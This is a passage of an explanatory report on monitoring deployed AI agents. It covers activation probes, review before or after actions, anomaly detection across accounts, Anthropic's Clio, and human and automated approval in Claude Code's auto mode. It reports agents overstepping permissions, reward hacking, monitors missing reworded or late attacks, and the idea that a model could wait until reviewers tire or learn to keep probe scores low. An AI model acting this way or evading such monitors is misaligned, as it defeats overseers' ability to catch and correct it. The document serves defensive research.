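Long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts but only 14% in short ones. A redesigned probe, which averaged scores over windows of ten tokens and took the highest result, cut the misses on long prompts to 3%. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it raised the training cost 22-fold. None of the monitors was reliable against attacks reworded to look innocent. The redesigned probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Google has deployed probes from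 this work with Gemini. The study examined only users' requests, so it doesn't show whether a probe could detect an agent going wrong after a harmless request.

#### OpenAI's safety reasoning

OpenAI has spent much more on some products. In October 2025 it said that safety reasoning, in which a model reasons through a written policy before giving a verdict, had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If the rest went to the products themselves, safety reasoning added up to 19% to their running cost. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts as it learns how people use the product. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small classifiers to decide which content to send to the reasoning model.

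The 16% is a maximum, and it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1% because OpenAI's safety reasoning covers many policies and also checks images and video, which it examines step by step during generation. Both figures come from the companies themselves. Judging by these figures, automated checking can cost from about 1% to about a fifth of a service's running cost, depending on how many dangers it covers and how often it uses a reasoning model.

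### The cost of a probe in service

A probe needs very little arithmetic, but a working service also has to move the activations, compute the scores and sometimes wait for them. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this overhead at Reflection AI, which develops the Beam model. Their probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score can reflect earlier messages. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions.

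They ran Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, with 64 users at once. When the probe ran on a separate fifth GPU, total output fell by 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because the system now used five GPUs instead of four. When the probe shared the existing GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. For a company with a fixed number of GPUs, 4.8% is the more realistic estimate of the loss. A large service might do better if one extra GPU could score the traffic of many others.

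Measured accuracy also depends on whether the researchers counted passages or whole sessions. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. In new sessions, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions, and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe's main advantage was therefore in finding where the harm occurred, which helps if the company wants to stop one step and let the rest of the session continue.

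The comparison doesn't show that probes generally beat language models, because the probe had specialised training while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one attempt at each passage. A 5% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking customers, since it would affect 50,000 harmless sessions a day in the example deployment. But the test sessions were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the probe flagged 0.56% at the same setting, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless calibration sessions, the probe still caught 80% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 65%.

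### Before the action or after it

A monitor that checks an action before it happens can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. Checking afterwards adds no delay and lets the monitor read the whole session, but by then the deployer can only limit or repair any damage. In the refund example, a check beforehand would naturally run after the model requests the refund and before the deployer's software contacts the payment firm. Some products, such as Claude Code in its auto mode, already run an automated check between the model's request and the action instead of asking a person for approval.

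The StepShield reviewer took about 0.7 seconds per step when it also read the five preceding steps, so checking all 50 steps of a session in the example deployment would add 35 seconds. If the deployer held only irreversible actions for review, of which there is fewer than one per session on average, the delay would average about 0.3 seconds per session. The deployer could also afford a better reviewer. At Claude Opus 4's price of 1.5 cents per step, reviewing 400,000 irreversible actions a day would cost $6,000, or 3% of the model bill.

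This makes a mixed policy attractive, in which the deployer reviews irreversible actions before they run and everything else afterwards. The deployer should also review changes to permissions and logging before they run, along with any transfer of private data to an outside address. An agent can undo a change to its own permissions, for example, but it may have used the extra access in the meantime.

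High recall over whole sessions can hide late alerts. In the Reflection AI test, the probe flagged 94% of the 2,828 sessions that contained harmful content. Its first alert came during or before the first harmful passage in 66% of the 2,828 sessions and after it in 28%. Some of the late alerts might still have prevented damage, because the first harmful passage could be a user's request and not an action by the model. Even so, the 94% recall overstates how often the monitor would have intervened in time.

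Companies also need to decide what happens when a monitor is slow or broken. Khatri's library lets a probe run inline, where it can stop the reply before the next token, or separately, where it adds no delay. An inline probe can have a time limit. If the probe exceeds it, the service can "fail open" and let the request continue, or "fail closed" and stop it. Failing open avoids interrupting customers during a fault but leaves their requests unmonitored, possibly without anyone noticing. The travel company could sensibly fail open when its agent looks up a booking and fail closed when the agent sends money.

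OpenAI runs some of its safety reasoning separately so that users don't have to wait, and it can still intervene if the check finds a problem. Its monitor for internal coding agents also checks actions only after they happen. The trade site SecurityBrief reports that the monitor could eventually check actions beforehand if the delay is reduced.

### Misuse by users and misconduct by the model

Most of these results concern people misusing a model rather than a model misbehaving on its own, with StepShield the main exception. The Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI monitors check for requests and replies about weapons or cyberattacks.

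Misconduct by a model is harder to recognise from the subject matter than dangerous content is. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but deleting a database may be what the user wanted or a serious mistake, depending on the model's instructions and permissions. A monitor for misconduct therefore needs to see the task and its limits as well as the action. Real examples are also scarce, so researchers usually have to create them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained three small open-weight models with cheating in anywhere from 5% to 90% of the training examples, then tested whether the cheating could be detected from their activations.

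Reward hacking means satisfying the literal test for a task without doing what the person wanted, for example by making a program pass its checks without fixing the fault. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a model with 14 million weights to detect it in records of coding agents' work. Training took 15 hours on a laptop. The model turns each record into a list of 128 numbers, which a linear probe then scores. At a false positive rate of 5%, this method caught 83% of the hacks, compared with 71% for a large language model acting as judge. The researchers estimate that it costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per record as the large model, but they calculated this from list prices and power use and did not measure it.

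A monitor this cheap could check every session and pass the suspicious ones to a stronger reviewer, but it relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, recall fell from 83% to 9%, and a version trained without reasoning reached only 23%. The language-model judge also did worse without reasoning, but it still caught 44% in the original benchmark. This limitation is serious because some developers don't return the reasoning to customers, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The researchers had also told the agents in the test to cheat, and another model then rewrote the agents' messages to remove references to those instructions. An agent that cheated unprompted might explain its actions differently.

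None of this shows that a cheap monitor would catch a model that was trying to avoid detection. Alfano and colleagues say their work leaves this open, especially if a developer also uses the probe's scores to train the model. Such training could reward the model for keeping its score low as well as for behaving better.

SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions by the company's own agents over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate security tests. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This suggests that it catches the misconduct people notice, but it doesn't show how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed.

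## Finding unusual patterns across many sessions and accounts

A monitor that judges one session at a time will miss harm that is visible only across many sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one such case. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

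A user can also split a task over many accounts, so no session contains enough of it to look suspicious. Slow drift is hard to spot because each day looks like the day before. If the travel company's agent gives slightly more generous refunds every week, each one may seem defensible while the yearly total climbs. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake. A misread fare rule looks like an isolated error in a single conversation, but if it happens in one session in 10,000, it happens 100 times a day in the example deployment.

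### Scoring a departure from normal

Engineers start by choosing things to count for each agent or account, such as sessions, refused permissions, or files sent to outside addresses. The counts from a period of ordinary work form the baseline. Suppose an agent's daily totals of outbound file transfers over nine days, in ascending order, were 36, 38, 39, 40, 41, 41, 43, 44 and 47. The mean is 41, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 3.3. On the tenth day the agent makes 61 transfers. Its score is:

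z = (today's count − mean) / standard deviation = (61 − 41) / 3.3 ≈ 6

A common rule is to flag any score above 3, so this day stands out clearly.

One extreme day in the baseline can distort the score, though, so an old incident can hide a new one. If there had been 200 transfers on the busiest of the nine days instead of 47, the mean would be 58 and the standard deviation 53, and the score for 61 transfers would fall to almost zero. Engineers can avoid this by replacing the mean with the median, which stays at 41, and the standard deviation with the median distance from that median. With the usual scaling, the score is then 6.7 whether the busiest day had 47 transfers or 200.

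Drift needs a different calculation. If transfers grow by 1% a day, they double in 70 days, but each day is only about 5% above the average of the previous nine and never comes close to the threshold. The deployer can instead freeze the baseline at a period that somebody has checked and keep a running total of the excess:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 41 − 2)

Here xₜ is the day's count, and the 2 is an allowance for ordinary variation. With an alarm at S = 17 (about five standard deviations), this method would detect the 1% growth on day 14, when the agent was making about 47 transfers a day. Random variation could move that date by several days.

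Adding counts across agents exposes work that somebody has divided among them. If 20 such agents each make five extra transfers, each scores only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. But their combined total is 100 above normal, and if the agents vary independently, its standard deviation is only about 15, so the group scores nearly 7.

These calculations can produce many alerts. A deployer that tracks 20 counts for each of 2,000 agents calculates 40,000 scores a day. Even if every count followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 would produce about 54 false alarms a day, and real counts usually have more extreme days than that distribution predicts.

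### Grouping sessions and linking accounts

Software can help analysts notice when a thousand people are asking for the same thing in different words, which counts can't show. It turns a short description of each session into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A method called k-means then sorts the sessions into groups. It picks a set of central points, assigns each session to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Analysts can then look for groups that are growing unusually fast or that contain many new accounts.

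The next step is to find out whether the accounts in a group belong together. For example, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of covert distillation (training one model on another's outputs) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The prompt is harmless alone, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns.

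In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more use than one person would generate. No single link between accounts is conclusive, because everyone in an office may share an internet address and colleagues may pay with the same company card. Investigators have a stronger case when several independent links point to the same group.

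### Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find such groups without having staff read conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model extracts attributes such as topic from each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio groups the conversations by embedding, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

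In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a million would cost about $490, or 0.25% of the example deployment's daily model bill. Agent sessions are much longer than most chats, so the real cost would be higher, but probably still small compared with the cost of having a strong model review every step.

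Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them. Some of the operations Clio exposed used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

Clio can also reveal weaknesses in per-session monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings with flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes, and they often wrongly flagged conversations about job applications and Dungeons & Dragons statistics. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers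 share.

Clio's privacy protections depend on why it is being used. For research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that contains private information. For safety work, Anthropic switches off both protections and can trace results back to accounts. A few authorised staff may then read flagged conversations. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group.

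Outside researchers have questioned the research protections too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of synthetic target chats. An audit that Anthropic commissioned did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it assumed too weak an attacker.

#### What Clio can miss

Clio finds patterns, so it is little use for detecting a single extreme event. Tamkin and colleagues say this, and add that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. It also doesn't cover what happens after a conversation ends. These limits are serious for anyone worried about loss of control, because one agent that disables its own monitoring once will not form a group. A behaviour common to thousands of copies might form one, if Clio extracts what the model did as well as what the user asked for.

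The results also depend on how analysts phrase their questions. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude usage through Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, and found that a poorly worded question could lead Clio to sort conversations into misleading categories. These errors are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations. They tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. The pilot also included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it provides little evidence about how businesses use agents. Anthropic does run Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but it excludes certain customers whose contracts forbid keeping data.

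### How long detection took

OpenAI has described a campaign that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, low-level activity began on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar pattern. By 28 July, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

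The 4,000 users sent an average of four prompts each over the two days, far too few to exceed a limit on individual accounts. They were detectable only because their prompts were similar. It is less clear how quickly OpenAI detected the activity. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted it on 1 July, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says only that the earliest observed activity was in the first week of July. Investigators may have found those early traces later, in old logs. OpenAI therefore responded about four days after the surge, or up to 27 days after the first activity, and the number of users nearly quadrupled during those last few days.

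A fake-news operation run by a French advertising company lasted longer. The company used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 sites that posed as independent local newsrooms. It sometimes gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences, and each rewrite on its own could pass for ordinary editing. Anthropic dates the signs of coordination to 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes. Its report gives no date for the ban but covers only disruptions from December onwards, so the ban came at least eleven weeks later. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, though few real readers engaged with most of them. Investigators traced the sites to a single Claude account through their shared hosting, which Anthropic would not have found in its conversation logs alone.

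These cases show that the methods can work, but they are a poor guide to how often they do. Developers choose which successes to publish and can't report operations they never noticed. Some investigations also start with a tip from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from an outside research group.

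Detection doesn't always end an operation. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges from that campaign between May and July 2026. In another case, the operator of a covert platform for biology researchers returned within days of a ban.

People ran all of these operations. Some of the evidence that exposed them, such as payment details and internet addresses, would not help detect a misbehaving model, because its copies all run on the customer's legitimate account. An investigator would have to look at what the copies did, such as whether agents with unrelated jobs began sending data to the same outside address.

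### Unstable baselines and harmless surprises

A baseline is useful only while normal work stays roughly the same. If a deployer changes its model every month and needs nine days to rebuild the baseline, it has no proper comparison for nearly a third of the time. A baseline long enough to include seasonal patterns might never be ready. Participants in the NIST workshops said they struggled to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. Rao and colleagues cite research on how agents and their surroundings can change.

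The deployer can reduce the problem by running the old and new versions side by side for a couple of weeks and comparing sessions from the same days. It can also compare each agent with others doing the same job. This won't reveal a fault that changes all of them at once, so the deployer still needs a record of how the previous version behaved.

Unusual activity often has an innocent cause. If a storm cancels hundreds of flights, the refund agent may issue ten times its normal number of refunds, all of them correct. Staff could suppress the alert for the day, but they could then miss refunds issued because of theft or a fault in the agent. It would be safer to adjust for the storm by comparing refunds with cancelled bookings, and to keep checking whether any one account receives several.

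People who expect monitoring can also make their activity look normal. Anthropic found a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A hacker who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, blending the traffic with the key owners' own. Linking accounts by payment method would have led investigators to the key owners instead of the hacker.

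### The comparison with card fraud

A bank that sees only its own customers' payments would miss many frauds. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard see more because they carry payment requests between a shop's bank and the bank that issued the card. Suppose criminals copy 300 cards from 40 banks at one petrol station. Each bank receives a handful of complaints, but the network can see that all 300 customers paid at the same place.

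No equivalent network covers AI developers. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for images. The biology platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different points in an operation. The US agencies say that distillers spread their activity over several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. The agencies recommend that developers, cloud platforms and API resellers compare activity. Some resellers could see requests to several developers' models, but the agencies say these resellers automatically obscure data about their users.

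Developers do share some information. Anthropic passes technical indicators, such as suspicious internet addresses, to other developers, and OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers usually share this information after one of them has identified the activity, whereas a card network can compare payments as they occur. Rao and colleagues also found no central body for reporting AI incidents, and one workshop participant was unsure where to report a model's behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw.

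Copying the card system would be difficult even if developers wanted to. A payment record is short and standardised, while an AI session may contain a customer's confidential documents. Cardholders also dispute payments they don't recognise, which helps the network identify fraud, but nobody receives a statement of what an AI agent did on their behalf. Developers could start with less sensitive data, such as coded versions of payment-card numbers, and look for matches without exchanging any text. This would miss operations that use a different card or stolen key for each developer.

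Data on faults in a single model are easier to pool, because its developer already serves many customers. Suppose an update raises the rate of a fault from 2 to 6 per 100,000 sessions. A company with 1,000 sessions a day would see the fault about once every 17 days instead of once every 50. Across fifty such companies, the weekly count would rise from 7 to 21. For rare, independent events the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count, or 2.6 here, so within a week the developer would see a rise of more than 5 standard deviations. It would need to recognise the fault in its own records or receive reports from its customers.

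## Deciding what people should review

People can approve an agent's action before it happens, while the agent waits, or review a session afterwards if a monitor flagged it. If the travel company's agent tries to refund $3,000, a supervisor can approve the payment first, or an analyst can read the flagged session the next morning and try to recover the money. The trade-off is the same as for automated checks before and after an action, except that a busy supervisor usually sees one step with little context.

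Neither is possible for everything. The example deployment takes about 400,000 irreversible actions a day, and spending just 30 seconds on each would take people about 3,300 hours.

### How false alarms use up reviewers' time

If 10 of the day's million sessions are bad, a tenth of the number assumed earlier, a monitor with 90% recall flags 9 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also raises about 500 false alerts, so its precision is 9 / 509, or about 1.8%. The table assumes that a reviewer needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alert.

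| False positive rate | False alerts per day | Precision | Hours spent on false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% | 8,300 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.8% | 83 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 1.7 |

If each reviewer can read for six hours a day, the 0.05% monitor needs about 14 people on duty and the 5% monitor needs about 1,400. Better recall would hardly change these numbers. If the 0.05% monitor caught all 10 bad sessions, it would produce one more true alert a day, and its precision would still be only 2%.

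Both of the higher rates are realistic, given that the rate was 5.6% for GPT-4.1-mini in the StepShield test and 0.03% for Kimi K3 on real users' sessions in Reflection AI's test.

### When people approve every action

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before most commands and file edits. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, which suggests they review a plan more carefully than a single command. Many have stopped looking at commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

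Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being studied. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

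The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, so adding the human would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, noted that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. This matters for loss of control because a model could make a harmful action more likely to be approved by waiting until late in a long session.

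The 13.6% figure probably understates what a careful person can do. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and a developer responsible for a live database would have more reason to read each command. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made the classification task easier than it would be in ordinary work.

People did much better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or reject every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. They saw far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers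 did, in a much shorter session, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Any of these differences could explain the better result, as could the different people and tasks.

Clear descriptions matter because a user can't judge a command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

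### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also allows unchecked edits to files inside the project, because users can normally inspect and undo those changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, a second Claude model. The classifier makes a quick decision first and reasons through the case only if that decision is to block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

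Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the first accuracy figures in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The quick first stage on its own missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Anthropic therefore accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

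In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

Even a 0.4% false positive rate would produce 200,000 wrongly blocked steps a day in the example deployment. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take people 33,000 hours. Auto mode avoids most of this work by telling the agent why the step was blocked, so the agent can look for a safer way to continue. It brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, as in an automated run, it ends the process.

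Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their work. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

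Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests, but heavy users may be more likely to choose auto mode, which would account for some of that difference. Still, the study suggests that a company can increase both output and safety by removing approvals if people had been approving almost everything anyway. It gives no reason to remove careful approval of a few important actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, but warns users not to substitute it for review of sensitive operations.

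### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. Each request made the goal clear but left the limits or the risk vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of those that went beyond the correct limits.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from edits to files inside the project, which the classifier didn't check. These made up about 37% of the 253 actions. When the usual delete command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 70% of the bad ones and blocking 32% of the harmless ones.

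Much of the remaining gap comes from how each test defined a bad action. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person had already recognised each one as a problem. Many of the bad actions in the 128 tasks could not be recognised from the request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it tried to delete a colleague's files too. The correct answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke unstated rules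 like this one.

A human with the same information might well have approved many of those actions. Those actions would still do damage in a real company, so the 81% is a fair warning about vague instructions, but not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use. Ji and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to the workload.

The November study also found that miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26% when the researchers added a statement of which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. The checkers also blocked fewer harmless actions. Stronger checking models did not reliably help. When the researchers reran the tasks with the limits stated, none of the agents attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The stated limits came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct, which a busy manager's instructions may not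 be.

Some errors remained because a checker identified limits but didn't enforce them. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A deployer could prevent this with a fixed rule that blocks any action outside the stated limits.

People may therefore do more good by writing clear limits once than by reviewing hundreds of actions, but the limits have to allow or forbid an action rather than send it back for approval. Before the assistant started work, Yan had one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only 40% of the overreach, less than the people who reviewed every action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach it was asked about.

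### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and judgement that can follow when people receive more alerts than they can examine properly. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have struggled with it for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how overloaded analysts switch off whole categories of alert, or skim the list and rely on the tool's severity scores. Both habits leave gaps that a skilled attacker can use, and so could an AI agent that learned which alerts nobody reads.

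Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the alert load at a US supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. The centre's network monitor produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020. Only about 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule worked correctly but the activity was legitimate. For the travel company, a large refund that a manager had already agreed to would be a benign trigger. Adjusting the detector's accuracy won't remove such alerts, because the detector needs information about the manager's decision.

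*Experiments show more mixed effects of false alarms on people.* In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists, judged whether suspicious logins needed investigation. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took 40% longer, and typically 33% of its escalations were correct, compared with 80% in the first group. Most of that drop comes from the second group having fewer real attacks to find. If people in both groups wrongly escalated a fifth of harmless alarms, precision would still fall from 80% to about 39%.

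The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught. But the session lasted less than an hour, so it provides little evidence of how reviewers would perform six months into the job. The paper also cites work by Sawyer and Hancock in which people missed more malicious emails as those emails became rarer. That effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless. In the example deployment, 98% of alerts are false even with the good monitor, so its reviewers could also miss real attacks for this reason.

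### Spending limited review time

A deployer can start with the reviewer hours it has and divide them among tasks. Suppose the example deployment has 20 reviewers who each read for six hours a day, which gives it 120 hours a day.

| Task | Cases per day | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the most harmful irreversible actions | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Reviewing alerts | 509 | 10 | 85 |
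| Auditing sessions that no monitor flagged | 90 | 10 | 15 |
| Reviewing planted bad cases | 60 | 10 | 10 |

These proportions are a starting point. When there are more alerts than reviewers have time to read, the deployer should leave the lowest-ranked ones unread and record that it did. Asking reviewers to hurry would make every judgement worse, and taking time from the audit would hide the monitor's failures during the busiest weeks.

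#### Rank by harm and reversibility

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to decide which actions need approval. Fixed rules block forbidden actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they could be undone.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
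| **Small harm** | Log it and audit a sample, as with a wrong seat assignment | Check automatically first, as with a $50 refund |
| **Large harm** | Check automatically first and review alerts quickly, as with a change to all ticket prices | Have a person approve it first, as with sending out the customer database |

Alerts can be ranked by expected loss. Suppose a monitor gives a $300 refund a 20% chance of being wrong, and the company usually recovers half the money. The expected loss is 0.2 × $300 × 0.5, or $30. Another alert concerns an export of customer records that has only a 1% chance of being unauthorised but would cost the company $100,000, none of it recoverable. Its expected loss is $1,000, so a reviewer should read it first. The figures will be rough, but ranking by probability alone would put the refund first.

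Approval prompts should say in plain language what the action will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that they also show whether the user could recover from a mistake. It cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product shouldn't take repeated approval as a sign of trust and stop asking for it.

Deployers can also reduce the number of alerts by improving the rules that trigger them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that security rules cause much more work when they don't limit repeated alerts or don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. A security centre reduced its workload without losing coverage by designing its rules better. If an agent tries to open the same forbidden file 40 times, the reviewer needs one alert that shows the number of attempts and whether any succeeded.

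#### Audit sessions that nothing flagged

Reviewers who read only alerts can't learn what the monitor misses. At the supercomputing centre, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the study period. A random audit can expose such gaps if the missed problem is fairly common. If reviewers check 90 randomly chosen sessions a day and find nothing wrong in a month's total of 2,700, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true rate of problems is below 3 / 2,700, or about 0.11%.

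Even then, there could be as many as 1,100 bad sessions a day. Like a sampled log, the audit is little use for very rare events. It would take about 30 years on average to reach one of the bad sessions that the example monitor misses each day. A deployer can improve its chances by also auditing sessions in which an agent had wide access or took an irreversible action. It should count these separately, since only the random sample gives a fair estimate for all traffic.

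#### Plant known bad cases

Planted cases show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The deployer mixes realistic records of misconduct into the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. In the plan above, each reviewer sees about three planted cases a day. These also raise the share of bad cases in the alert queue from 1.8% to about 12%, which may help reviewers stay attentive.

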